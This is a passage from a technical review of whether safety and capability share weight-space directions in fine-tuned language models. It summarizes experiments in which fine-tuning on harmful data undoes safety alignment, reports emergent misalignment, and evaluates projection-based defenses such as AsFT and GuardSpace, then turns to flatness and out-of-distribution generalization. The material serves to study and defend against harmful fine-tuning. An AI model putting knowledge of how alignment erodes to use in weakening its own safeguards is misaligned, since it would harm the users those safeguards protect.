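Behavior can also return to its earlier state without the weights doing so. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models whose weights had been edited to strengthen or weaken one direction in their activations. Fine-tuning could undo much of the change in behavior. It also moved the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random ones, but hardly at all in the way that would reverse the edit. The mean cosine similarity with the original weight pattern was 0.071, which corresponds to about 0.5% of the squared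 length, so the old behavior must have returned through other changes to the weights.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a similar gap between activations and weights when narrow training on bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. Removing a particular subspace from the activations throughout training kept broad misbehavior at 0%, compared with 27.5% when the researchers removed a random subspace of the same size. Removing the same subspace from the weight gradients instead changed nothing. Training evidently produced other weight changes that moved the activations in the same way. A defense that blocks a fixed set of weight-space directions could fail for this reason too, even if the fine-tuning loss had no curvature.

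## Whether safety and capability depend on separate directions

Many defenses try to keep a model safe by steering fine-tuning away from the directions that safety depends on. They rely on safety depending on only a few directions (concentration) and on other abilities not depending on those same directions (separateness). These claims are easy to confuse, but the eigenvalues of a safety Fisher matrix are evidence only about concentration.

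Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, that start at zero, and a safety loss of $50x^2$. The loss has curvature 100 along $x$ and none along $y$, so safety is as concentrated as possible. Whether safety is also separate from capability depends on what the model learns next. The table gives the final math loss and safety loss for three possible math tasks.

| Math loss | Ordinary training | Change in $x$ deleted afterward | $x$ frozen during training |
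|---|---|---|---|
| $50(y - 0.2)^2$ | math 0, safety 0 | math 0, safety 0 | math 0, safety 0 |
| $50(x - 0.2)^2$ | math 0, safety 2 | math 2, safety 0 | math 2, safety 0 |
| $50(x + y - 0.2)^2$ | math 0, safety 0.5 | math 0.5, safety 0 | math 0, safety 0 |

When the task needs $x$, safety is concentrated but not separate from the task, and protecting $x$ prevents any learning. When only the sum of $x$ and $y$ matters, ordinary training moves both weights to 0.1. Deleting the change in $x$ afterward undoes part of what the model learned, but if $x$ is frozen from the start, the model can learn the task by changing $y$ alone. So a defense can succeed even when safety and capability are not fully separate, as long as the model can learn the task without changing the protected weight.

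### Directions that amplify both

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety and capability depend on separate directions in five models with one to seven billion weights. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the official chat model's and called the difference the alignment update. An SVD splits this update into pieces $\sigma\, u v^\top$, largest first, where $v$ is a direction in the layer's input and $u$ is the direction of the resulting change in its output. The candidate safety subspace is the span of the top $k$ output directions $u$.

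They then fine-tuned the chat model on 20,000 math problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful question-answer pairs. From each weight change $\Delta W$ they kept only the part inside the subspace, $U_k U_k^\top \Delta W$, where the columns of $U_k$ are the top $k$ output directions. As controls, they used randomly selected singular vectors of the alignment update and the singular vectors of a random matrix.

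Projection shortens an update as well as changing its direction, so a drop in harmfulness after projection could come from the shorter length alone. The controls account for this, because all three kinds of subspace kept about the same share of the update's squared length. That share grew in proportion to $k$ for both math and harmful updates, so neither was concentrated in the alignment subspace.

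The effects on behavior did differ. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K math problems and harmfulness (graded from 1 to 5) for half of the directions. The random half comes from the random matrix.

| Model | Math: chat model | Random half | Top half | Full update | Harmfulness: chat model | Random half | Top half | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% | 22% | 25% | 36% | 2.80 | 3.34 | 3.51 | 4.07 |
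| Llama-2-7B | 20% | 25% | 26% | 30% | 1.74 | 2.15 | 2.61 | 3.41 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 53% | 55% | 61% | 1.55 | 1.74 | 1.92 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% | 64% | 65% | 72% | 1.47 | 1.66 | 1.81 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 75% | 76% | 81% | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.66 | 2.12 |

In every model, the top half preserved more of both the math gain and the harm than the random half did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly affect behavior in general and that safety is entangled with general learning. They found the same pattern when they projected single layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in a Llama model trained for safety with DPO. Projection hardly changed general knowledge or refusals of harmless questions in the two models they checked.

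The amplification may not be equal for harmfulness and math, though. In Llama-2-7B, the top half kept 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 25% for the random half. For math, the shares were 60% and 50%. The advantage over random directions was larger for harmfulness in four of the five models and about equal in Llama-3.2-1B. But the math differences are only one to three percentage points, which is close to the sampling error for GSM8K's 1,319 questions. The results rule out a subspace that affects only safety, but one could still affect safety more than capability.

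The alignment update was also unlikely to isolate safety, because it includes all the training that turned the base model into a chat model. That training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's math accuracy from 21% to 47%. To get a purer safety update, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned base models on safe answers only, and again found no separation between safety and capability. But this training didn't make the models very safe. It lowered Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the official chat model.

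In another experiment, they fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful data and then removed the top directions from the finished update. Both accuracy and harmfulness fell, but accuracy fell more than when they removed random directions, for a similar gain in safety. (These results come from the paper's plots. The table seems to list the results of keeping the directions instead.) Deleting the alignment subspace from a finished update therefore seems to be no better a defense than deleting random parts of it. The experiment doesn't test defenses that block the directions during training, when the model can still learn the task another way.

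### Measuring how much two subspaces overlap

Some other subspace could still be specific to safety, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared whole updates with each other. For two updates $V$ and $W$ of the same matrix, they took the top output directions that hold a chosen share of each update's squared length. With these directions as the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$, the overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_V^\top Q_W\|_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}, \qquad \text{with an average of } \frac{\max(k_V, k_W)}{d} \text{ for random subspaces}$$

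where $k_V$ and $k_W$ are the numbers of directions and $d$ is the number of outputs. The numerator adds up the squared cosines between the two sets of directions. The overlap is 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one and 0 if they are perpendicular. The random baseline is the $d/n$ argument from the first section. For subspaces of 100 and 400 dimensions among 4,096 outputs, it is 0.098.

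All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap most, since they change safety in opposite directions and the measure ignores sign. But this pair didn't have the largest overlap in any layer of any model. In the official chat models, the math and harmful updates overlapped most. This might be because the math and harmful training runs started from the same weights and used the same settings. That wouldn't explain why the math and alignment updates overlapped most in the models trained only on safe answers.

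A more serious limitation is that the measure compares only output directions. In a layer with two inputs, for example, harmful requests might activate the first and math problems the second. One update changes the output by $u$ when the first input is active, and another changes it by the same $u$ when the second is active. Their overlap is 1, the maximum, even though they are perpendicular in weight space and each affects only one behavior. Removing $u$ from the outputs would delete both updates, while blocking the first input would delete only the one that affects harmful requests.

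Singular vectors also differ from Fisher eigenvectors. An SVD of an update ranks directions by how far training moved the weights, regardless of how much the movement affects the loss. If safety training moves one weight by 0.1 with curvature 100 and another by 1 with curvature 0.01, the SVD ranks the second weight higher, even though the first movement changes the safety loss by 0.5 and the second by 0.005. The subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues tested could therefore miss the directions that safety is most sensitive to.

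A more direct test would look for directions $v$ where the ratio of safety curvature to math curvature, $v^\top F_{\text{safety}}\, v \,/\, v^\top F_{\text{math}}\, v$, is large. A first check that takes little compute is to average the squared dot product between gradients from safety answers and gradients from math answers. This average equals the trace of $F_{\text{safety}} F_{\text{math}}$, which is zero only if the two matrices share no sensitive directions.

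### The alignment direction as a safe path

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It treats the whole alignment update as a single direction and measures how far a model can move along it before becoming unsafe. For comparison, it also moves the same models along a direction obtained by fine-tuning on harmful data.

| Model | Tolerated distance along alignment | Along harmful fine-tuning | Ratio |
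|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.129 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.659 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.307 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call the safe region a narrow basin and suggest that the dangerous directions are perpendicular to the alignment direction. The table supports a weaker claim, because the second direction came from training a model to be unsafe and so was likely to be damaging. That direction is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006, but so are random directions, and models tolerate long steps along those.

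One paper reports a cosine of 0.0085 for random directions and treats the lower cosine between harmful updates and the alignment direction as a sign of special structure. That baseline is far too high. Two random directions in a single matrix of 16.8 million weights typically have a cosine of about 0.0002, and the typical value across a whole model is smaller. Compared with these values, the harmful updates overlap with the alignment direction more than chance would predict.

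These results and those of Ponkshe and colleagues can both be true because a single direction is much smaller than a subspace. Moving along the alignment direction can only strengthen or weaken all the changes from alignment training together, in fixed proportions. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the top half of the output directions allows 8.4 million independent weight changes, since each of the 2,048 output directions can combine with any of the 4,096 input directions. Harmful training can use that freedom to connect the same outputs to different requests.

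#### Direction or length?

The AsFT defense adds $\lambda \|(I - C)\,\Delta W\|^2$ to the training loss, where $C$ projects onto the alignment direction. In the main experiments, 10% of the training examples were harmful. On math problems, AsFT lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of unsafe answers from 56.0% to 14.4% and raised accuracy from 23.8% to 26.0%.

If $C$ projects onto one direction, the penalty is almost the same as a penalty on the update's total length. An update with a cosine of 0.0006 has only 0.00004% of its squared length along the alignment direction, so the penalty acts on practically all of it. (If the $d$ in the published formula, $C = d(d^\top d)^{-1}d^\top$, is instead the whole matrix of weight differences, $C$ is the identity whenever that matrix is invertible, and the penalty vanishes.)

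The paper's main ablation doesn't show whether the safety benefit comes from the direction of the weight updates or their length. Penalizing the component along the alignment direction left the models unsafe, but that component is so small that penalizing it should do almost nothing. A better control would exempt a random direction from the penalty instead of the alignment direction. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from shorter updates. An ordinary L2 penalty hardly improved safety in the previous section's experiments on training settings, which is evidence against this explanation, although those experiments used different data.

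Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, compared AsFT with their own method, running it at six times the original learning rate. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on math problems, AsFT cut the average success rate of direct harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) to 5.3%, from 20.8% with ordinary fine-tuning of all weights. But math accuracy was also lower, at 19.7% instead of 41.2% for Llama and 36.6% instead of 69.8% for Gemma-2-9B. Qwen2.5-7B lost no accuracy but became no safer. The Llama and Gemma results are what one would expect if AsFT's penalty had kept the models from learning much.

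### Claims of a separate safety subspace

Other researchers argue that safety does have its own low-rank subspace. Gu, Wang and Mao make the strongest claim in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, where they describe singular vectors that "only contribute to safety". *LoX* (2025) defines the safety subspace much as Ponkshe and colleagues do, using the top output directions of the alignment update, and proposes that fine-tuning reduces safety by counteracting them. That could be true even if those directions also serve other abilities.

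Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Safety at One Shot*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a database task mixed with 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate to 96.7%. Training it for ten passes over a single refusal then lowered that rate to zero, while its score on the database task fell only from 97.3 to 97.1. In a similar test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, scores for general knowledge and conversation stayed the same, so the repaired model wasn't just refusing everything. At least one weight change can therefore greatly affect safety while barely affecting the other abilities tested.

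Their explanation is that safety gradients have low rank. The top 20 singular values held 86% to 95% of the squared gradient norm in four models. But a gradient from one example can't have a higher rank than its number of tokens, and the refusal example they show has 16 words, question included. A harmless exchange of the same length might look just as concentrated. (The top 100 singular values held only 95% to 98%, so the measurement may have included more than one example.)

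They also estimate that the intrinsic dimension of safety is below 20, because adding the gradient's top 20 singular components to each weight matrix restored refusals. But these components were added in fixed proportions, so together they form one direction in weight space. Twenty is the rank of the change to each matrix, not the number of independent directions. The result shows that moving the weights along one well-chosen direction can repair safety, but many other directions might still damage it.

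*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds that safety gradients occupy a low-rank subspace, that gradients for useful tasks span a broader one, and that the two are often negatively correlated. This supports the claim that safety is concentrated in a few directions, but not that those directions are separate from the ones for capability, since separate gradients would have zero correlation. The paper's defense removes the conflicting part of each task gradient, and it reportedly maintains nearly full safety with little loss on the task. If so, the tasks were like the one in the opening example that depends only on $x + y$, which can be learned without moving the weights in the sensitive direction.

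### Blocking changes by input

GuardSpace, a defense that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, separates behaviors by a layer's inputs instead of its outputs. It records the input activations $X$ that harmful prompts produce and builds a projection $P$ onto the directions that these activations don't use, so that $PX = 0$. Fine-tuning may then change the weights only by $\Delta W P$. The layer's output on the recorded prompts stays the same, because

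$$(W + \Delta W P)X = WX$$

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on math problems, again with 10% harmful data:

| Method | Unsafe answers | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| AsFT | 14.4% | 26.0% |
| GuardSpace without the projection | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| GuardSpace | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The projection accounted for nearly all of the effect and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, though it lowered accuracy by 6.1 points on a news classification task. This is the best evidence here that a model can still learn when a safety subspace is blocked. It doesn't contradict the overlap results, because those compare output directions. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and math prompts share many of their strongest activation directions, but GuardSpace needs only enough room to learn in the directions that are least active on harmful prompts.

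The guarantee is weaker in practice than in the equation. With 520 prompts of ten tokens each, $X$ has 5,200 columns, more than the 4,096 input dimensions of a typical layer in this model. Usually every direction therefore has some activity, and the projection has to allow directions where it is slight. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same kind of projection, explicitly keeps the directions with small eigenvalues.

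Small leaks can grow from layer to layer. Suppose fine-tuning changes one layer's output on harmful prompts by 0.1, in a direction that those prompts previously left unused. The next layer's projection does not limit weight changes along that direction. If that layer's weights have changed by 10 along it, the leak changes the layer's output by 1. Separation within each layer therefore guarantees separation across the model only if it is exact.

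Results for this family of defenses also vary. Kim, Won and colleagues retested SaLoRA, which likewise projects low-rank updates away from the activations of harmful prompts. With SaLoRA, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B were both slightly less safe than with ordinary LoRA and lost about two points of math accuracy. Safe LoRA, which projects a finished update onto an alignment subspace, made both models about two points safer but lowered their accuracy by two to three points.

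Kim, Won and colleagues also measured how much safety prompts and math problems overlap in their inputs to the weight matrices. Their method rotates each matrix's input coordinates to match the main activation directions on harmful prompts, then freezes the 10% of rotated weights with the largest safety gradients. On new examples, the frozen part covered 53% of the squared activation for safety prompts and 36% for math problems. Without the rotation, the shares were 32% and 29%. Rotation therefore makes the protection more specific to safety, but the frozen weights still cover much of the activation for math problems.

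The effect on behavior was correspondingly modest. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing the most important weights without rotating them lowered the attack success rate from 20.8% to 9.2%, and adding rotation lowered it to 6.9%. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 40.4% without rotation and to 39.0% with it.

Projection can also protect capability during safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) removes the directions that matter for general abilities from each safety gradient. If safety depended on exactly the same directions, the projection would leave nothing to learn safety from. The method recomputes the protected directions at regular intervals. This also addresses the argument by M. Springer and colleagues that updates can start perpendicular to a sensitive subspace and later bend into it.

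## Whether flatness predicts performance on new data distributions

Testing a trained model on a new data distribution changes the loss landscape but not the model's weights. Many researchers expect flat minima to help in this setting too, so they use sharpness on the training data to predict performance on the new distribution. The evidence is hard to interpret, partly because papers use "out-of-distribution performance" to mean three different things.

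| What researchers measure | What changes after training |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on shifted test data | Only the data |
| Forgetting after fine-tuning | Only the weights |
| Transfer to a new task | Both |

Flatness is most directly relevant to forgetting, because the weights actually change. In OLMo-2 7B, Kalra and colleagues computed an update direction from a fine-tuning mix and looked for the step size at which a different loss, such as the loss on general web text, began to rise. A smaller step means that this loss is sharper along the update. When the mix was mostly mathematics, the web-text loss was about ten times as sharp by this measure as the losses on other tasks. Adding web text to the mix reduced that sharpness, and the sharpness curves for the different tasks crossed at about 70% web text. In real training runs, the best compromise between mathematics and general knowledge came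 at about 60% web text.

The low-rank method EFlat-LoRA looks for flat minima while fine-tuning a model for a new task. Deng and colleagues report that it beat ordinary LoRA by 1.0% on average on a set of language tasks. That score reflects how well a model learns a task it is trained on, so it could improve even if the model handles shifted data no better.

The rest of this section is about shifted test data.

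### The argument for flat minima

Andriushchenko and colleagues summarize the usual intuition that a flat minimum should still have a low loss if new data slightly change the loss surface. This argument depends on four premises.

1. The shift moves the loss surface sideways in weight space and leaves its shape roughly the same.
2. It moves the surface no further than the distance over which someone measured sharpness.
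3. The sharpness measure covers the direction of that movement.
4. The models being compared have similar training losses, since a flat model can also be a bad one.

The two-weight model from the first section illustrates the argument. Its training loss is $(w_1 + w_2 - 10)^2 + 0.01(w_1 - w_2)^2$, and training ends at $(5, 5)$. Changing the right answer in either training case shifts the loss surface without changing its shape. If the right answer in the first case rises from 10 to 11, the minimum moves to $(5.5, 5.5)$ and the loss at $(5, 5)$ becomes 1. If the right answer in the second case rises from 0 to 0.1 instead, the minimum moves equally far along the flat direction, to $(5.5, 4.5)$, but the loss at $(5, 5)$ becomes only 0.01.

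The first premise fails when the inputs change. In the first section's new case, with inputs $(1, -1)$, the steep and flat directions swap, and measuring flatness on the training data would not reveal this.

### When a shifted input equals a shifted weight

There is one exact link between data and weights. A linear layer turns its input $x$ into $Wx$. If the input changes by $\delta$, the output changes by $W\delta$, and a change in the weights can do the same:

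$$W(x + \delta) = \left(W + \frac{W\delta\, x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right) x$$

Changing the input $x$ of a weight matrix $W$ by $\delta$ has the same effect on the output as adding $W\delta x^\top/\|x\|^2$ to $W$, because $x^\top x = \|x\|^2$. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) proves this for the last block of a language model. The weight change has rank one and length $\|W\delta\|/\|x\|$, and no shorter change has the same effect. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) extends the idea to whole networks by assuming that every small change to an input has a matching change to the weights.

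However, the formula contains $x$, so each input gets its own weight change, while ordinary sharpness applies one weight change to the whole dataset. For example, suppose a layer has weights $(5, 5)$ and input $(1, 1)$, and noise in the new data adds 0.2 to the first entry half the time and subtracts 0.2 the other half. The matching weight changes are $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(-0.5, -0.5)$, so no single weight change matches both cases.

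Some shifts are equivalent to a single change in the weights. If the same matrix $A$ turns every input $x$ into $Ax$, replacing $W$ with $WA$ has the same effect as the shift. Brightening images and rotating them by a fixed angle are examples, because each new pixel is a weighted sum of old ones. Noise, blur that varies from image to image, and a switch from photographs to drawings don't apply the same matrix to every image.

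The $m$-sharpness of Foret and colleagues could close this gap. With $m = 1$, it finds a separate worst-case weight change for each example, so it limits the damage from any shift that affects each example in the same way as some weight change within the radius. But realistic shifts may need a large radius. For example, in a network that takes raw pixels, brightening every image by 10% has the same effect as raising every first-layer weight by 10%. The main ImageNet results from Andriushchenko and colleagues use groups of 256 images and a radius that lets each weight change by only 0.2% of its size.

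The same algebra gives a bound on slopes. If $f$ is a network's output and $W$ its first layer, then

$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\, \|\nabla_W f\|$$

where $\|W\|$ is the most by which $W$ can stretch a vector. A network whose output barely responds to its first-layer weights therefore barely responds to its input, unless the factor in front is large. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) points out that because of this factor, the bound alone can't explain the strong correlation between sharpness and input sensitivity that Ma and Ying found in 2021. Multiplying $W$ by 10 and dividing the next layer by 10, for example, makes $\|\nabla_W f\|$ ten times smaller and leaves the response to the input as it was.

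A model is right to ignore small changes in its input only if the correct answer stays the same. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) identifies this condition as a hidden assumption of Hessian-based flatness measures. The assumption is reasonable for a photograph of a cat with slightly different lighting, but much less so for a mathematics problem in which one digit has changed.

### Weight averaging and a bound

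Weight averaging made flatness a popular goal for handling new data distributions. Stochastic weight averaging continues after ordinary training with a high or cyclical learning rate and averages the weights from along the way. *SWAD* (2021) collects these weights more often and argues that flat minima generalize better to new domains. It builds on averaging rather than sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) because averaging led to flatter minima.

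*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) accepts that weight averaging works very well on new domains but gives three reasons to doubt that flatness is the reason. First, the theoretical bound behind the claim doesn't control the error due to the distribution shift. Second, averaging does better on new domains than SAM, which optimizes flatness directly. Third, adding SAM to averaging helps on familiar data but doesn't on new domains. The second isn't a strong objection if averaging finds the flatter minimum, as *SWAD* reports, but the third is harder to reconcile with the flatness explanation.

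Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, tried to supply the missing theory. They divide the space of possible examples into $K$ cells. With $N$ training examples and a loss that never exceeds $M$, they prove that with probability at least $1 - p$,

$$L_{\text{new}} \le L_{\text{train}} + M d + 2\epsilon + 3M \sqrt{\frac{2K \ln 2 + 2 \ln (2/p)}{N}}$$

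Here $d$ is the sum, over all cells, of the difference between the cell's share of the training data and its share of the new data, and $\epsilon$ is the largest possible difference in loss between a training example and another point in the same cell. A second theorem bounds $\epsilon$ by an expression that grows with sharpness, which the paper defines as $\|w\|^2$ times the trace of the Hessian. That theorem covers networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so $w$ contains only the outgoing weights.

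Flatness enters the bound only through $\epsilon$, so it helps only with shifts that stay inside a cell. If the new data land in cells without any training examples, $d$ is 2 and the bound is above $M$, the largest possible loss, however flat the model is. The last term can also push the bound above $M$. In one of the paper's synthetic experiments, which has 500 training examples and 1,000 cells, that term is about $5M$ for $p = 0.05$. Reducing it to $0.1M$ would take about 1.25 million examples.

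Their experiments agree with the theory, but the ridge regression result has a simpler explanation. Ridge regression fits a linear model with a penalty $\beta$ on the squared length of its weights. The researchers rotated the true weights away from those that generated the training data and found that a larger penalty gave both lower sharpness and lower error after the shift. Suppose the true weights have length 1, and the model learns them exactly without a penalty but at half their length with one. For standard Gaussian inputs, the expected squared error is the squared distance between the learned and true weights. The errors without and with the penalty are 0 and 0.25 before the shift, and 4 and 2.25 after the true weights rotate by 180 degrees. The penalized model has lower error at any angle above about 41 degrees just because its predictions are closer to zero.

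The penalized model also isn't flatter in the usual sense, since the penalty adds $\beta$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training objective. The sharpness measure of Zou and colleagues still falls because it multiplies the Hessian's trace by $\|w\|^2$, which falls faster than the trace rises.

They also trained small four-layer networks on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees, leaving out one angle each time for testing. Across four training methods with six random seeds each, flatter networks were more accurate on the missing angle. This is fairer evidence, but the test is close to the most favorable one possible. A fixed rotation is one of the shifts that a single weight change can match, and the main plot covers only the angles from 15 to 60 degrees, so each missing angle lies between two that the network trained on. The researchers also had to rescale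 the sharpness values to compare the training methods.

### Sharper models that did better

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran a much broader test. They measured adaptive sharpness, which scales each perturbation to the size of its weight, and compared it with test error using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher error, minus the share in which it has the lower error. If flatness helps, the correlation should be clearly positive.

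| Models | Differences between them | New data | Correlation of sharpness with error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Data augmentation, weight decay, dropout | Artistic renditions, sketches, difficult photographs | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, training time and other settings | The same three sets | Consistently negative |
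| 50 copies of BERT fine-tuned on sentence pairs | Random seed only | HANS, which penalizes shortcuts such as word overlap | At most 0.04 |
| 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, augmentation, SAM radius | Corrupted images | No clear trend |

The learning rate is a plausible cause of the CLIP result. CLIP had learned its features from a far larger dataset than ImageNet, and fine-tuning at a high learning rate overwrites more of them. A high learning rate also tends to lead to flatter minima, so flatness need not be the reason the flatter models were worse on sketches. The learning rate could also explain the positive correlations in other studies, since a high learning rate often helps when a network trains from scratch.

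The BERT test is the cleanest of these because all the copies were trained with identical settings. They did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on one part of HANS ranged from 5% to 55%, and sharpness did not predict this large difference. BERT is also a language model, although it is small by today's standards and was tested with a classifier on top.

On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, sharpness correlated with error among ResNets with the same augmentation settings. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the researchers normalized the output scores. For vision transformers without normalization, it was −0.68, so the sharper model had the lower error in 84% of pairs.

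Andriushchenko and colleagues also use a simple model to show why no single measure could work for all data. The model is linear, with each coefficient $\beta_i$ stored as a product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, its average-case sharpness is the sum of the $|\beta_i|$, and its worst-case sharpness is the largest $|\beta_i|$. Suppose $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ both fit the training data. The first solution is flatter by the average-case measure (1 versus 2), and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure (0.5 versus 1). Which solution is right depends on whether the true pattern involves one input or all four.

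Mason-Williams and colleagues compared models trained from the same starting weights, with the examples in the same order, so that only the regularization differed. These are their results for a ResNet-18, averaged over ten seeds. The corrupted images have noise, compression artifacts and similar defects. A higher Fisher–Rao norm means a sharper model.

| Training data | Accuracy on corrupted images, ordinary training | With augmentation and SAM | Fisher–Rao norm, ordinary training | With augmentation and SAM |
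|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.6% | 71.4% | 0.032 | 5.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.8% | 45.4% | 0.29 | 4.18 |
| TinyImageNet | 28.3% | 35.3% | 0.48 | 25.2 |

The better models were 14 to 170 times as sharp by this measure. Regularization can also produce sharper and better models on language data, according to an appendix.

The fourth premise may fail here, though. The ordinary CIFAR-10 model classified essentially all its training images correctly and was badly overconfident, while the regularized one classified about 98% of them correctly and was well calibrated. Confidence lowers curvature, so the ordinary model might look flat just because its predictions on the training images are so confident. Comparing the two models at equal training loss, or after normalizing their output scores, would help test this explanation.

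The results also don't show that sharpness is good for a model. Weight decay alone doubled the Fisher–Rao norm on CIFAR-10 but left accuracy on corrupted images at 58.6%. In a smaller experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified the test points perfectly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. Sharpness can therefore reflect how finely a task requires a model to distinguish inputs.

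### Flat models that fail on every new input

The counterexamples so far are sharp models that perform well, so flatness could still be sufficient for good performance, even if it isn't necessary. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) tested this weaker claim in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, using unseen data from the training distribution, where the claim should be easiest to defend.

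Their inputs are lists of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs with biases. They construct a solution in which each hidden neuron responds to only one input, a training example. The resulting network gives the right answer on every training example and outputs zero on every other input, so with 100 training examples and $d = 30$, it fails on all but 100 of about a billion possible inputs.

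They prove that no network that fits the training data has a smaller Hessian trace. For squared error and a perfect fit, the trace is

$$\mathrm{tr}\, H = \frac{2}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\|^2$$

and each squared gradient in this problem is at least $2\sqrt{d+1}$. For $d = 30$, the smallest possible trace is thus about 22.3, and the memorizing network attains it. So does a network with four active neurons that computes the product correctly for all inputs. The two are exactly tied, since the formula contains only training inputs and the networks differ only on the others.

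Whether SAM found solutions that generalize depended on the architecture. With biases, it reached flatter solutions than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, but they generalized much worse. Without biases, it generalized perfectly, and Wen and colleagues prove that all the flattest solutions generalize in that case, given enough data. With a simplified form of layer normalization, some of the flattest solutions again memorize the training data, but SAM found ones that generalize almost perfectly. Something besides low sharpness must explain why it found those.

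These are tiny networks on an artificial problem, so we can't infer from them how often large models end up in bad flat minima. But they do rule out a general theorem that the flattest solutions perform well on new inputs, let alone on inputs from a different distribution.

### Flat directions as a source of error

Flatness can even be a warning sign. A direction may be flat because the training data do not constrain it, and predictions on new data may then depend on it heavily. *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) uses this idea to test individual inputs. The test measures how much of a new input's gradient lies along the low-curvature directions of the training Hessian. If that part is large, many models that fit the training data equally well would make different predictions for the input.

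In the two-weight model, a step of length 1 along the flat direction raises the training loss by only 0.02. The step changes the prediction for the input $(1, -1)$ by 1.41 but doesn't change the prediction for $(1, 1)$, so the method would flag only the first input.

Madras and colleagues used their score to detect inputs from other distributions and to identify models that rely on misleading correlations. Computing the score requires choosing how many sharp directions to exclude, and *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) notes that this choice isn't trivial. The choice would be even harder for a language model whose eigenvalues follow a power law without a clear gap.

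A high score means that the training data don't determine the answer, but the model's prediction may still be correct. For the input $(1, -1)$, the weights $(5, 5)$ and $(7, 3)$ get the same score, although only $(7, 3)$ gives a wrong prediction.

### Comparing the directions themselves

The most direct test would ask which directions account for a model's error on new data. If $g$ and $M$ are the gradient and curvature matrix of the new data's loss at the trained weights, and the curvature along $v$ is positive, then moving the weights along $v$ could lower that loss by at most about

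$$\frac{(v^\top g)^2}{2\, v^\top M v}$$

At $(7, 3)$, the squared error on the input $(1, -1)$ is 16. Along the direction that is flat for training, the slope is 11.3 and the curvature is 4, so the formula gives 16, which is the entire error. Along the steep direction, the slope is zero. In a real network, one could apply the formula to the sharpest directions of the training loss and to a sample of flatter ones. We know of no study that has done this.

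Rangel DaCosta and Scott (2025), in *Contrast transfer functions help quantify neural network out-of-distribution generalization in HRTEM*, come closest to testing this. Their networks have about 14 million weights and outline nanoparticles in simulated electron-microscope images. They took 48 networks, each trained at one of three focus settings, and computed the 12 sharpest Hessian directions on images from all eleven settings at four points during training. They report that these directions became aligned across datasets as training went on, and that the Hessian spectra also overlapped best for the datasets on which the networks generalized well. They suggest that curvature could predict performance on new data well.

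The similarity of the images could explain both findings. Two nearly identical focus settings would produce nearly the same Hessian and accuracy, whether or not the shared directions cause any errors. A useful control would compare two datasets that look equally different from the training images, one on which the network does well and one on which it does badly.

Their main experiments also show that error on new data can change for reasons unrelated to the position of the weights. Networks trained on images at zero defocus almost always did better at other defocus settings than at zero. Images at zero defocus carry less information about the particles, so the task was easier at the other settings.

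Few language-model studies make even the simpler comparison between sharpness and accuracy on shifted data. Apart from the BERT experiment, we found no test that holds the weights fixed and changes only the data, and none that compares the sharp directions for the two kinds of data.
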